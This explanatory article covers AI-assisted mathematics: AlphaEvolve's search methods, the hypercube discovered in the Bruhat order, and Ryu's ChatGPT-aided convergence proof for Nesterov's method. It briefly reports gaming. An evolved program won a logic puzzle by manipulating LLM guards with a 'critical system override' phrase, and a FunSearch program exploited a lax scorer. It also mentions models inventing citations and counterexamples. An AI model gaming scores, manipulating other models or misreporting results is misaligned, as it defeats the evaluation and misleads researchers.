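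The researchers noticed the error because they knew the true answer. In an open problem, the same score might have looked like a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network, and the search then converged on the right curve.

In another experiment, cheap LLMs played three guards in a logic puzzle about hidden prizes. The evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions and then had to open a door. It soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Over further rounds, the questions became manipulative. The final version won $110 every time by telling the guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth, so it was no longer solving the puzzle as the researchers had set it.

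The method also needs a score that rewards partial progress. Erdős and András Gyárfás asked whether every network whose points each have at least three lines must contain a loop whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. A network either is a counterexample or isn't, so the researchers scored networks by counting the unwanted loops. They found no counterexample among networks of up to 40 points. A network with few such loops may be no closer to a counterexample than one with many. Outside researchers quoted in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* expected the method to suit only a narrow range of tasks.

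Results also depend heavily on what the user knows, and experts on a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums stay between −2 and 2. Without hints, AlphaEvolve reached length 200 before progress slowed. After a suggestion about the kind of pattern to try, it reached 380 in the same time, still far short of the known maximum of 1,160. On a different problem, it could not beat the existing record until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. Georgiev and his coauthors write in their abstract of constructions found "autonomously", which fairly describes the loop once it is running, but people chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and often supplied an important idea.

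### Does encouragement help?

Gómez-Serrano also told Quanta Magazine that AlphaEvolve seemed to work better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this". He added, "We don't know why."

There is little evidence for this. The paper's controlled experiments compare different LLMs and different amounts of parallel computing, but not prompts with and without encouragement. The closest thing to a test is a problem that involves leaving as many points as possible out of a q×q grid while keeping a certain property. Without hints, the number of points AlphaEvolve left out grew only like q log q. The researchers then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that figure. But this prompt included a fact about the answer, so the improvement may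 have had nothing to do with encouragement.

A proper test would run the same prompts many times with and without the encouraging sentence, because results vary by chance between runs. For their experiment on parallel computing, the researchers averaged between 10 and 100 runs per setting. Google DeepMind's public *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) has prompts, scoring code and starting programs that such a test could use for many of the 67 problems, but it doesn't include the code for AlphaEvolve itself.

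### What changed in 2026

AlphaEvolve was closed to the public at first, but Google now offers it to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the default LLM for experiments created before 30 June 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon for those created from 26 October. Users can run AlphaEvolve with much newer models than the 2025 study used. Others had already built open-source systems on the same principle, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

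Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, credits the system with helping to solve Erdős problems and improving lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. These numbers measure how large a network must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. The report also describes commercial uses, such as a logistics company improving its routing efficiency by 10.4%. Google DeepMind selected the successes in the report, which, unlike the 67-problem study, does not list failures.

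A search can't prove by itself that something is impossible, but it can find objects that researchers use in such a proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes an example from theoretical computer science, in which AlphaEvolve searches for finite structures that fit into a larger mathematical argument. Researchers use that argument to prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can get closer than a certain margin to the best solution of some problems. One of these is the traveling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

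Newer LLMs can also make such discoveries without an evolutionary loop. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) assembled 113 mostly unsolved problems with public checking programs. A model submits a Python function, and the program checks the result. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three results that settled an open question or improved on the best published answer, although most leading models solved fewer than 10% of the problems. The test doesn't compare these models with AlphaEvolve on the same problems, so it doesn't show whether an evolutionary loop still adds anything.

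The checks also differ in what they establish. The program can test every required property of an arrangement of points submitted by a model. When a model submits a formula for an unknown constant, the program compares the formula's value with up to 20 known digits of the constant, and a match is strong evidence but not a proof.

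## A structure nobody was looking for: hypercubes among permutations

Most of AlphaEvolve's records are single objects of a particular size. In October 2025, an overnight run produced a rarer result, a program whose pattern kept working as the size grew. Jordan Ellenberg, Nicolás Libedinsky, David Plaza, José Simental and Geordie Williamson turned that pattern into a theorem about shuffled cards.

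### From shuffled cards to intervals

A permutation is an order in which a set of items can appear. Three cards have six permutations: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. One way to measure how far a permutation is from sorted order is to count its inversions, the pairs in which a higher card comes before a lower one. The permutation 123 has none, 213 has one and 321 has three.

We can draw an arrow from one permutation to another whenever swapping two cards, not necessarily neighbors, turns the first into the second and increases the number of inversions. If a path of arrows leads from one permutation to another, the first is smaller in the Bruhat order. The Bruhat interval between them is the set of all permutations on paths from the first to the second, including those two.

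Take the interval from 213 to 321. Swapping cards 1 and 3 in 213 gives 231, and swapping cards 2 and 3 gives 312. Both have two inversions, and one more swap turns either of them into 321:

```
       321
      /   \
   231     312
      \   /
       213
```

This is a square, or two-dimensional hypercube. Each corner of a k-dimensional hypercube corresponds to a list of k yes-or-no answers, and an edge joins two corners whose lists differ in exactly one answer. Here the questions could be "Is card 1 last?" and "Is card 3 first?" For 213 both answers are no, for 321 both are yes, and the other two permutations have one yes each.

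Few intervals are hypercubes. The number of corners of a hypercube is always a power of 2, so the interval from 123 to 321, which contains all six permutations, can't be one.

### The d-invariant

The five mathematicians wanted to know how large a number called the d-invariant can get. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, define it with the R-polynomial, a formula that belongs to each pair of permutations x and y with x below y. If y has ℓ more inversions than x, the polynomial begins

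R(q) = q^ℓ − d · q^(ℓ−1) + lower powers of q,

and the number d is the d-invariant. For the square, the polynomial is (q − 1)² = q² − 2q + 1, so d = 2.

We can also find d from the picture alone. We start with some of the arrows that add exactly one inversion. Whenever the collection contains two neighboring sides of a square, we add the other two sides. The smallest number of starting arrows that yields all the others in this way is d. Patimo proved this for permutations, and *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Barkley, Gaetz and Lam, 2026) extended the proof to a much wider family of groups.

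In the square, two neighboring arrows are enough. Two are also enough for the whole interval from 123 to 321, which is one level taller. A three-dimensional cube is as tall as that interval but needs all three arrows that leave its bottom corner. In general, d can't exceed an interval's height. For a hypercube, d always equals the height, so large hypercubes have large d-invariants.

The maximum matters in several fields. In representation theory, which uses matrices to study symmetry, d determines one coefficient of the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are among the field's basic tools. In algebraic geometry, each interval corresponds to a space called an open Richardson variety. Mathematicians can describe this space with many overlapping coordinate systems, and d counts the "frozen" coordinates that all the systems share. It is also the dimension of a group of symmetries of the space.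 For n cards, the obvious symmetries account for at most n − 1 dimensions, so if d is larger, the space has other symmetries.

### From hand-made examples to an overnight run

For up to seven cards, the group could find the maximum by checking every pair of permutations. For more cards, they had their own construction, with d = 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. They wanted to know whether a larger d was possible.

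Quanta Magazine starts the story with AlphaEvolve, but Ellenberg and his coauthors first tried its forerunner, FunSearch, with a small, cheap language model. Within half an hour, FunSearch had produced programs almost as good as their own construction. One of them returned three permutations instead of the required two, and the scoring program ignored the third. After the researchers adjusted a number by hand, the best program reached 2n − 5 for all n. The experiments cost about $10 and gave no improvement.

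Ellenberg then asked Adam Wagner of Google DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve on the problem. The prompt included the group's existing bound, along with advice that searching would not help with large decks and that the model would need a general construction in the long run. It ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" The run used generalizer mode, and the score was the average d-invariant for decks of 10 to 50 cards.

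After several hours, the programs did better than the old construction at most sizes, but d still grew at about the same rate, roughly 2n. By morning, d was growing faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run had tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, and its calls to Gemini would have cost about $70 at public prices.

### Reading the program

The winning program had about 50 lines, and much of the code did nothing useful. One search routine almost never ran. Another searched a large class of constructions and always chose the same one. The scores were more informative than the code, because they suggested a pattern. Doubling the deck from n to 2n cards seemed to double d and add n, which gives d values of 1, 4, 12 and 32 for decks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 cards.

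Ellenberg noticed that only about five lines are needed when the number of cards is a power of 2. If we number the cards and positions from 0 in binary, with m digits for a deck of 2^m cards, the lower permutation, x, reverses the digits. With four cards, 00 and 11 stay the same while 01 and 10 trade places, which gives 1324 in the usual numbering. The upper permutation, y, reverses the digits and also changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, which gives 4231 for four cards.

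For eight cards, these were the same two permutations the group had already found by hand without seeing the rule behind them. They saw the rule in the program, which applied it to decks of different sizes.

They next computed the R-polynomials for 8 and 16 cards. Both were powers of (q − 1), as they would be if the intervals were hypercubes, and the group recognized the pattern. They had not asked AlphaEvolve for a hypercube, and in Quanta Magazine Ellenberg describes the result as a "gigantic hypercube which we had not anticipated was there". But they already suspected that large d-invariants were related to large hypercubes, and in the preprint they call the discovery "not completely surprising".

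### The theorem

The theorem they proved has two parts. For every whole number m ≥ 1:

- the interval from x to y consists of exactly those permutations of 2^m cards that are dyadically well-distributed;
- this interval is a hypercube of dimension m · 2^(m−1).

Each card can be plotted as a dot in a square grid, with its position in the deck along one side and its number along the other. There are m + 1 ways to divide the grid into 2^m equal rectangles whose sides are powers of 2, from tall, thin rectangles to short, wide ones. The order of the cards is "dyadically well-distributed" if, in every one of these divisions, each rectangle contains exactly one dot. Sudoku has a similar rule with threes in place of twos, since any one digit appears once in each row, column and 3×3 box of a finished puzzle.

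With four cards, the rule means that each half of the deck must contain one low card (1 or 2) and one high card (3 or 4). Sixteen of the 24 permutations qualify. Four questions tell them apart:

- Are the first two cards in ascending order?
- Are the last two?
- Does 1 come before 2?
- Does 3 come before 4?

Every combination of answers fits exactly one of the 16 permutations. The four answers are all yes for 1324 and all no for 4231. Changing one answer swaps two cards, which adds or removes exactly one inversion. For example, changing the first answer for 1324 gives 3124, and changing the third gives 2314. The 16 permutations are therefore the corners of a four-dimensional hypercube. The general proof uses the same idea with m · 2^(m−1) questions.

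For a deck of n = 2^m cards, the hypercube's dimension is ½ n log₂ n. With 1,024 cards the dimension is 5,120, while the group's earlier construction gives a d-invariant of 2,044. No hypercube in the Bruhat order can have a dimension more than a constant factor larger.

Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". Specialists in another field had been using the permutations for decades and had already counted them. The permutations give well-distributed sets of dots, which help with estimating averages from samples, for example in pricing financial securities. According to Ellenberg and colleagues, nobody had noticed that the permutations form a Bruhat interval.

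Other mathematicians soon built on the theorem. One question in the preprint was whether the extra symmetries of the open Richardson variety for these hypercubes carry over to the closed variety, which includes the boundary. In *Unexpected toric Richardson varieties*, Gorsky, Kim and Sherman-Bennett (2026) proved that they do, and that the same holds for a larger class of intervals.

In October, *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (Elek, 2026) gave a second proof that the intervals are hypercubes. A "word" is a shortest list of swaps of neighboring cards that produces the upper permutation. It is magic if there is only one way to delete swaps from it and get the lower permutation. For instance, 123 becomes 321 by swapping the last two cards, then the first two, then the last two again. The only way to get 213 from this list is to keep just the middle swap. Each of the other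 two swaps can be kept or deleted independently, which gives the four corners of the square.

### How creative was AlphaEvolve?

AlphaEvolve found pairs of permutations with high scores and a program that generated them. It did not identify the hypercube or prove anything. People chose the question, wrote the scoring program and asked for a general construction. They then worked out which lines of AlphaEvolve's program mattered, recognized the hypercube and wrote the proof. *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI* (Libedinsky, 2026) describes much the same division of work, although its title credits AI with finding the hypercube.

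Libedinsky had read what the system wrote during the run, and was more impressed by it when talking to Kakaes: "If it was a human, it would be an extremely creative human." In one passage, the model wrote that it was about to try something "truly outlandish" and named it after a submarine maneuver. Language models can describe any step in such colorful terms, so the description is poor evidence of a new idea.

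The program is better evidence because it went well past a bound that five experts and FunSearch had failed to beat. The researchers also searched the logs for signs that the model took the permutations from the literature on well-distributed points. They found none, but they found mentions of bit reversal, a standard programming operation that reverses binary digits in the same way. The creative step may have been to try a familiar operation on a problem where nobody had thought to use it, and mathematicians would readily call a colleague creative for doing that.

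But AlphaEvolve's scoring did not reflect how good the idea was. The logs contain earlier programs that computed exactly the right permutations for powers of 2. AlphaEvolve dropped them because they did badly on other deck sizes, and only two of the 41 sizes in the test, 16 and 32, are powers of 2. It later found the same permutations in a program that also did well on the other sizes. A mathematician who saw the early programs might have looked into those two scores. Ellenberg and his coauthors point out that a better scoring rule would have identified the programs too. A larger deck can always do at least as well as a smaller one, so the rule could have credited each size with the best result for any deck up to that size.

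Williamson (2026), in *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, calls this the only case he knows of in which AlphaEvolve solved a problem for general n. That is slightly too strong, because AlphaEvolve also found tilings of perfect-square grids for an Olympiad problem, although the answer to that problem was already known.

### Two weeks against 20 minutes

Williamson had worked on Bruhat intervals with an older kind of AI. In 2020 he began a project with DeepMind on the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which holds that the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial of two permutations depends only on the shape of the interval between them. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* explains that it is hard to develop any intuition about the intervals that matter because they are so large. The team trained a neural network to predict the polynomial from the interval, then examined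 which arrows most affected its predictions, which led them to a new formula. According to Williamson's slides, the stages of the project took about two weeks, two months and seven months.

The formula gave mathematicians a new way to attack the conjecture, which Barkley and colleagues described as still open in February 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Enter the centaur*, incorrectly writes that the mathematicians went on to prove it.

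The older method took a lot of engineering, and few mathematicians could train and inspect a neural network without help. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that an experiment now takes 20 minutes with LLMs, when two years earlier it would have taken two weeks. He added that "most of the time it doesn't work".

The speedup matters most because of that failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one experiment in 50 succeeds. Fifty experiments would take almost two years at two weeks each, but about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. Few people would start a two-year search with those odds. Williamson's times are one person's estimate for setting up and running an experiment, and they don't include the work that follows a success. In the hypercube project, more than two months passed between the overnight run and the preprint of 3 January 2026.

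The newer method also isn't open to everyone. Thomas contrasts the 2021 work, which Williamson says could run on a laptop, with the "significant resources" behind the AlphaEvolve project. The successful run cost about $70, so computing was less of an obstacle than getting access to the system and being able to read the code it produced. Williamson doubts that coding agents are much use to mathematicians who can't already program.

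## Using a chatbot as a research partner: Ryu's proof about Nesterov's method

A chatbot is much easier to start using than AlphaEvolve. A mathematician can describe a problem in ordinary language and ask for a reference, an idea or a proof, without writing a scoring program or having a contact at Google DeepMind. *The Agentic Researcher*, a practical guide by Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), calls this using AI as a "consultant", the lowest level on its scale that involves AI. The researcher asks the questions, judges the answers and has to supply the background again in each new session.

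### Worth talking to, though often wrong

One early use of chatbots was finding literature. Igor Pak told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is "fantastic" at finding references and connections that Google Scholar misses, because Google Scholar doesn't search by meaning. Searching by meaning helps because different fields of mathematics often have different names for the same object. For instance, people who study well-distributed points already knew the permutations in the hypercube project, but a search for "Bruhat interval" would probably not have found their papers.

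A reference is also easy to check, since the mathematician can open it and look for the theorem. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and October 2026. One wrote that AI very quickly finds key lemmas (smaller results that serve as steps in a proof) in textbooks thousands of pages long. Another tested a model on a lemma. The model's output described the lemma as well known, with citations in the literature, but the model could not produce any, and its proof was faulty.

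Johannes Schmitt found that during 2025 LLMs also became useful for their ideas, though still not for full answers. He puts up with "the pain of talking to this bullshitting model", but many other researchers stop using a model if everything it writes is slightly wrong.

Both reactions can be reasonable, because the value of such a conversation depends on how quickly a person can spot a mistake. If one argument in five is sound, someone who needs ten minutes to check each argument will spend 50 minutes, on average, to get a sound one. That saves a lot of time if finding it alone would take a day, but someone who needs a day for each check will spend five days. About one in five of the arguments Ernest Ryu got from ChatGPT were sound when he used it in October 2025 on a problem in optimization theory, his own field.

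### Gradient descent and Nesterov's method

Optimization theory studies methods for finding the lowest value of a function f. The function may depend on thousands of variables, but we can picture it as a landscape in which f(x) is the height at the point x. Ryu's problem concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom. The straight line between any two points on the graph of a convex function is never below the graph.

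The simplest method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the steepness at x and points uphill, so each step goes the opposite way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (1/L) ∇f(xₖ).

The number L is a limit on how fast the slope can change, and dividing by it keeps the steps short enough to be safe. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a faster method, which adds a second line:

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L) ∇f(yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁) (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

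The method starts with x₀ = y₀, and a common choice for the numbers tₖ is (k + 2)/2. The fraction in the second line is then k/(k + 3), which starts at 0, 1/4 and 2/5 and approaches 1. The second line moves the point further in the direction of its last move, to where the method measures the next slope. This is called momentum, and it increases as the search goes on.

Take f(x) = x²/20, whose lowest point is x = 0 and whose slope at x is x/10. Let L = 1, which makes the steps rather cautious. (In a problem with many variables, some other direction may be ten times as steep, and the steps have to be safe there too.) Starting from 10, both methods go to 9 and then to 8.1. Gradient descent next goes to 7.29. Nesterov's method first moves on to 8.1 + ¼(8.1 − 9) = 7.875, and a step from there leads to about 7.09. The gap then widens:

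| Step | Gradient descent | Nesterov's method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.29 | 7.09 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 2.82 | −0.19 |
| 15 | 2.06 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 1.22 | −0.13 |

Nesterov's method arrives much sooner, but it overshoots and has to turn back. Ryu's problem was whether such movement always dies out.

### What was already known

Quanta Magazine oversimplifies and misstates the open question when it writes that Nesterov could not prove that his method would converge to "the optimal value", and that nobody else could for 42 years. The optimal value is the lowest height, and the title of Nesterov's 1983 paper gives the method's rate of convergence to it. After k steps, the height above the minimum is at most a constant divided by k², compared with a constant divided by k for gradient descent. Taking ten times as many steps therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 100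 with Nesterov's method and 10 with gradient descent.

The open question, as Jang and Ryu (2025) explain in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, was whether the points xₖ always settle on one point. If the landscape has a single lowest point, as in the example above, the points must approach it because the heights approach the minimum. But a valley with a flat floor has many lowest points, so the heights could approach the minimum while the point kept wandering along the floor. Even ever-shorter steps wouldn't rule this out. For example, a point whose position along the floor is sin(ln k) moves less and less at each step but travels between −1 and 1 forever. Mathematicians had long known that gradient descent always settles on one point, but nobody had proved this for Nesterov's method.

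It is also unclear whether the question is as old as the method. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) credits the conjecture to Hedy Attouch and co-authors, about a decade earlier. The oldest of the four works that Jang and Ryu cite for the open question dates from 2011.

Specialists had come close. They often replace the separate steps with smooth motion, like that of a ball rolling through the landscape with friction that weakens over time:

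Ẍ + (r/t) Ẋ + ∇f(X) = 0.

Here X is the ball's position at time t, Ẋ is its velocity, Ẍ is its acceleration, and r sets the amount of friction. Nesterov's method corresponds to r = 3. For any r above 3, researchers had proved that the ball settles on one point. For r = 3, they had a proof only in one dimension or for special kinds of functions. *Rate of convergence of the Nesterov accelerated gradient method* (2017), by Attouch and two colleagues, calls r = 3 the critical case.

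### Three evenings in October

Ryu and several others in the field had already tried the problem without success. In the summer of 2025 he started using ChatGPT to fill gaps in his lecture notes, and it sometimes found errors in his reasoning or a simpler proof. For his first test of it in research, he wanted a question that others had failed to solve but that might still have a short answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) reports that he worked from 8 p.m. to midnight on three consecutive evenings, after his son had gone to bed.

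Ryu began by asking GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, to prove that the rolling ball settles. Its proofs were wrong, but the steps before the error were sometimes correct and useful. Ryu checked each proof and added the sound parts to a growing list of established facts in his next prompt. If an idea was only partly right, he asked the model to develop the part that seemed promising. He also decided when to give up on an approach, and tried nearly a dozen in all.

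Ryu had more success asking the model to check an argument in a new chat than in the one that had produced it, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). The growing prompt made this practical because it let him carry over the results without the failed attempts. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe such manual bookkeeping as a weakness of ordinary chatbots. Their Google DeepMind system keeps a shared working paper and a permanent record of failed approaches.

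Ryu finished the proof for the rolling ball on the third evening, after about 12 hours of work, and announced it on the social network X on 21 October. The proof for Nesterov's actual method, with its separate steps, followed on 24 October. He gave ChatGPT the first proof, stated the new theorem and asked for a similar proof.

### The key idea

The proof is short. For any lowest point z, specialists already used a quantity they call an energy:

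E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖².

Here f* is the minimum height, and the double bars stand for length. The energy is never negative and never increases, so it approaches a limit. Mathematicians already knew this, and they use it to prove that the heights converge quickly.

Suppose that the ball doesn't settle. It can't escape to infinity, so it must keep coming back close to at least two different lowest points, a and b. The new step is to subtract one energy from the other. The term with the height is the same in both, and so is the term with the square of the speed, so both disappear. What remains involves only D, the squared distance from the ball to a minus the squared distance from the ball to b:

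t D′ + 2D = E_a − E_b,

where D′ is the rate at which D changes. The right side approaches a limit because both energies do. Multiplying the equation by t turns the left side into the rate of change of t²D. In the long run, D is therefore a weighted average of the past values of the right side, divided by two. An average of values that settle down also settles down, so D approaches a limit.

But if a and b were different points, D couldn't have a limit, because the ball keeps returning to both. If they were 3 units apart, for example, D would be close to −9 whenever the ball was near a and close to 9 whenever it was near b. So a and b must be the same point, which means the ball settles.

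The proof for separate steps uses the same subtraction. Each new value of D is then a weighted average of the previous value and a quantity that approaches a limit. The weights make the starting value matter less and less.

Earlier researchers had mostly tried to extend the proof for r above 3, which depends on showing that two integrals are finite. Jang and Ryu suspect that these integrals can be infinite when r = 3. If so, that approach could not have worked. They consider the new proof simple in hindsight and think people could have found it without AI, but the subtraction was not obvious to the specialists who had tried to solve the problem.

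### Who found what

Jang and Ryu write that ChatGPT generated candidate arguments, helped to rule out unproductive directions quickly and produced the final argument, while they filtered out the errors, kept track of what was established, picked the promising lines and decided when to drop the others. OpenAI's 2025 article gives Ryu a little more credit for the last step. According to the article, the model proposed a way to restructure the equations that was wrong as written. Ryu saw what was valuable in it, made it rigorous and wrote out the proof himself.

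Ryu's decision to start with the rolling ball may have mattered as much as any single idea in the proof. GPT-5 and later models failed when he and Jang asked them to prove the result for separate steps directly.

Boţ and his coauthors also contributed to the second half. After seeing the post of 21 October, which contained what they call a "surprisingly simple" proof, they worked out the case of separate steps on their own. They sent Ryu their manuscript on 24 October, the day he announced his. Their version also covers spaces with infinitely many dimensions and FISTA, a related method for functions with sharp corners. They found Ryu's first proof for separate steps unnecessarily convoluted. The paper's simpler version rests on a lemma about averages that they had pointed out to him and Jang.

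Jang and Ryu later found that GPT-5 Pro could produce the rolling-ball proof from a single prompt that another researcher, James R. Lee, had sent them. They judged the model's third attempt correct. But the prompt included the facts that the statement is true and that it helps to compare pairs of possible resting points, neither of which anyone had known at the start.

The third attempt, which Jang and Ryu print in full, also has a gap. It subtracts the integral of s(f(X(s)) − f*) over time from an energy and assumes that the result cannot fall without limit. That would require the integral to be finite, but it is one of the two that they suspect may be infinite. The single prompt did produce the crucial subtraction, which is sound, and the argument given above can replace the faulty part.

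The first version of the paper also contained a more serious error, in its partial results for r between 1 and 3. Jang and Ryu later found that the error invalidated the whole argument for these results, which ChatGPT had generated, and they withdrew the claim. They had already rejected about 80% of the model's arguments, but they checked this one less carefully because it was for a side result that looked like a natural extension of the main proof.

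### How much time ChatGPT saved Ryu

Ryu estimates that ChatGPT let him explore possible approaches three to ten times faster. At that rate, his 12 hours of work would have taken 36 to 120 hours without it, or roughly one to three working weeks. This agrees with his other estimate, that the problem could have taken weeks of focused work. He adds that he would have given up after three days without ChatGPT, whose steady supply of new ideas kept him going.

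These are one person's estimates, published by the company that makes ChatGPT, and Ryu had joined its staff by the time of the second article. He had earlier worked on the same problem without AI and failed. This is stronger evidence, and it makes it likely that the model helped, although he also knew more about the problem by October than on his first attempt.

AI saved time mostly in the first half of the work. Jang and Ryu are confident that they could have gone from the rolling ball to Nesterov's method without AI in one or two days. The two announcements came three days apart, and Boţ and his coauthors made the same step in that time.

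A single success can't show how much time mathematicians save on average, especially since Ryu chose a problem he thought might have a short solution.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a less selective test. The experimenter gave GPT-5 the first version of a paper on gradient descent and asked whether it could derive the result of the second version. It got about halfway. The experimenter had tried no other paper, so at least this was not the best of many attempts.

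### Time saved and lost by others

de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026), in *Banach lattices and phase retrieval*, report both gains and disappointments. They study how to reconstruct a signal from measurements that record its strength but lose its phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. Their experience with LLMs includes three quite different episodes:

- In late 2024, after several weeks on a different problem, they asked GPT for ideas. It suggested combining three standard tools that they had thought too naive to work. Its attempt to do so was completely wrong, but they later proved the result with exactly those tools. They did not get another new mathematical insight from an LLM until March 2026.
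- That month, GPT-5.4 suggested a strategy for a problem they had long been stuck on. The details were again largely wrong, but the researchers quickly saw that the strategy would work. Less than 72 hours later they had a complete proof that had passed a computer check in Lean.
- They then extended the proof to a much more general case, with LLMs doing part of the work and Lean checking each stage. This took about six weeks, roughly as long as they would have needed to write the proof by hand. They did find it more instructive and enjoyable.

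The researchers saved a lot of time when they lacked an idea and could recognize a good one at once, but they saved none when they knew what to do and had to get many technical details right.

The statistician Dobriban had a similar experience with GPT-5 Pro. In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025), he describes pasting a theorem and its proof into the chat, asking for a better bound, checking the answer by hand and explaining any mistakes to the model. Each turn took from a few minutes to 25 minutes. But the model skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in, according to a passage quoted in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026). The same paper quotes Schmitt as observing that some models claimed counterexamples that turned out to be false.

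Experiences differed widely in the survey by Brandenberger and her coauthors. One respondent can now spend an hour proving a lemma that might once have taken a few days. Another spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. A third finds that AI tools often cause delays, even though their output describes them as time-savers. The output includes code that doesn't exist and persistently inaccurate definitions, and checking it takes this respondent longer than working things out from books and colleagues.

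A fourth respondent said that AI suggestions keep them from getting stuck but have also led them to miss observations that should have been obvious: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". The respondents volunteered, and Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of their comments, so the survey shows the range of experiences well but not how common each one is.

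At least one controlled experiment has tested AI tools on a narrower task, translating written proofs into Lean. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people six problems each and let them use AI tools on three. With the tools, the probability of a correct translation rose by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). The tools added an estimated 7 minutes per problem, but the interval ran from a saving of 44 minutes to a loss of 57, so it is unclear whether they saved time. The experiment also predates the spread of coding agents that can run and correct their own work, and translating a known proof is a different task from finding a new one.

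In most of these accounts, checking takes up much of the time that the model saves. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) tried to have a second copy of GPT-5 do most of the checking, by criticizing the first copy's proofs until it found no more faults. They reported that this settled almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But they warned on the front of the paper that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct. The final step, in which Lean and a person check each proof, was taking much longer than they had expected.

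Ryu has since automated much of his procedure. In August 2026, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta presented AutoOPT in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*. The system designs the fastest possible methods in the same family as gradient descent and Nesterov's method. It first searches numerically for a good method, then uses LLMs to work out the exact formula and a proof, and finally checks the proof in Lean. People still interpret the result and write it up.

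## When a model's proof gives people the idea: Vakil's case and the question of credit

Ernest Ryu got his proof from conversations in which most of the model's arguments were wrong. Ravi Vakil, Jim Bryan of the University of British Columbia and Balázs Elek of the University of New South Wales instead got a correct proof of a simple case from an AI system, and reading it showed them how to prove the general one. They worked with Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, who were then at Google DeepMind. The five posted their result on 12 January 2026 in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps* (Bryan, Elek and colleagues, 2026).

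### Moving lines and planes

A flag in three-dimensional space is a line through the origin together with a plane that contains it. The flag variety is the space whose points are all such flags. In higher dimensions, a flag is a longer chain, with a line inside a plane, the plane inside a three-dimensional space, and so on.

A map from a sphere to the flag variety assigns a flag to every point, so the line and the plane turn as we move around the sphere. The group studied maps given by polynomials and fixed the flag at one point. Quanta Magazine calls these maps embeddings, but a map may assign the same flag to several points. In the three-dimensional case, three polynomials give the direction of the line, and three more give the direction perpendicular to the plane. The highest exponent in each triple is its degree, and higher degrees allow more complicated motion.

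For each choice of degrees, the maps form a separate space. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that, as the degrees grow, this space looks more and more like the space of all continuous maps. By one rough measure of shape, that limiting space has the same form as the set of invertible n×n matrices (those whose effect another matrix can undo), where n is one less than the dimension in which the flags sit. Bryan and Elek had also found that, for the lowest degrees they considered, the space of maps matches these matrices exactly, apart from some extra flat dimensions. The surprise was evidence of a match at the degrees in between. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that this was "not supposed to happen until you reached infinity".

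The evidence came from counting the maps, which are finite in number if we replace the complex numbers with a finite number system. In the smallest such system, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. If the line has degree 2 and the plane has degree 3, the line can move in 48 ways. It stays inside one fixed plane in 24 of these and doesn't in the other 24. Each of the 48 motions allows exactly eight motions of the plane, although one might expect the moving plane to have more freedom in one case than in the other. This makes 384 maps, or 6 × 2⁶, where 6 is the number of invertible 2×2 matrices of 0s and 1s.

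The theorem extends this pattern to flags in any dimension. Suppose the degrees satisfy 0 < dₙ < … < d₁, and let D = 2(d₁ + … + dₙ). Then

[space of maps] = [GLₙ × A^(D − n²)].

GLₙ is the space of invertible n×n matrices, and A^(D − n²) is flat space of dimension D − n². In the example, n = 2 and D = 10, so the flat space has dimension 6 and contains 2⁶ points. Square brackets denote a space's class in the Grothendieck group of varieties. Roughly, two spaces have the same class if we can cut one into pieces and reassemble them into the other. Spaces with the same class also have the same number of points over every finite number system.

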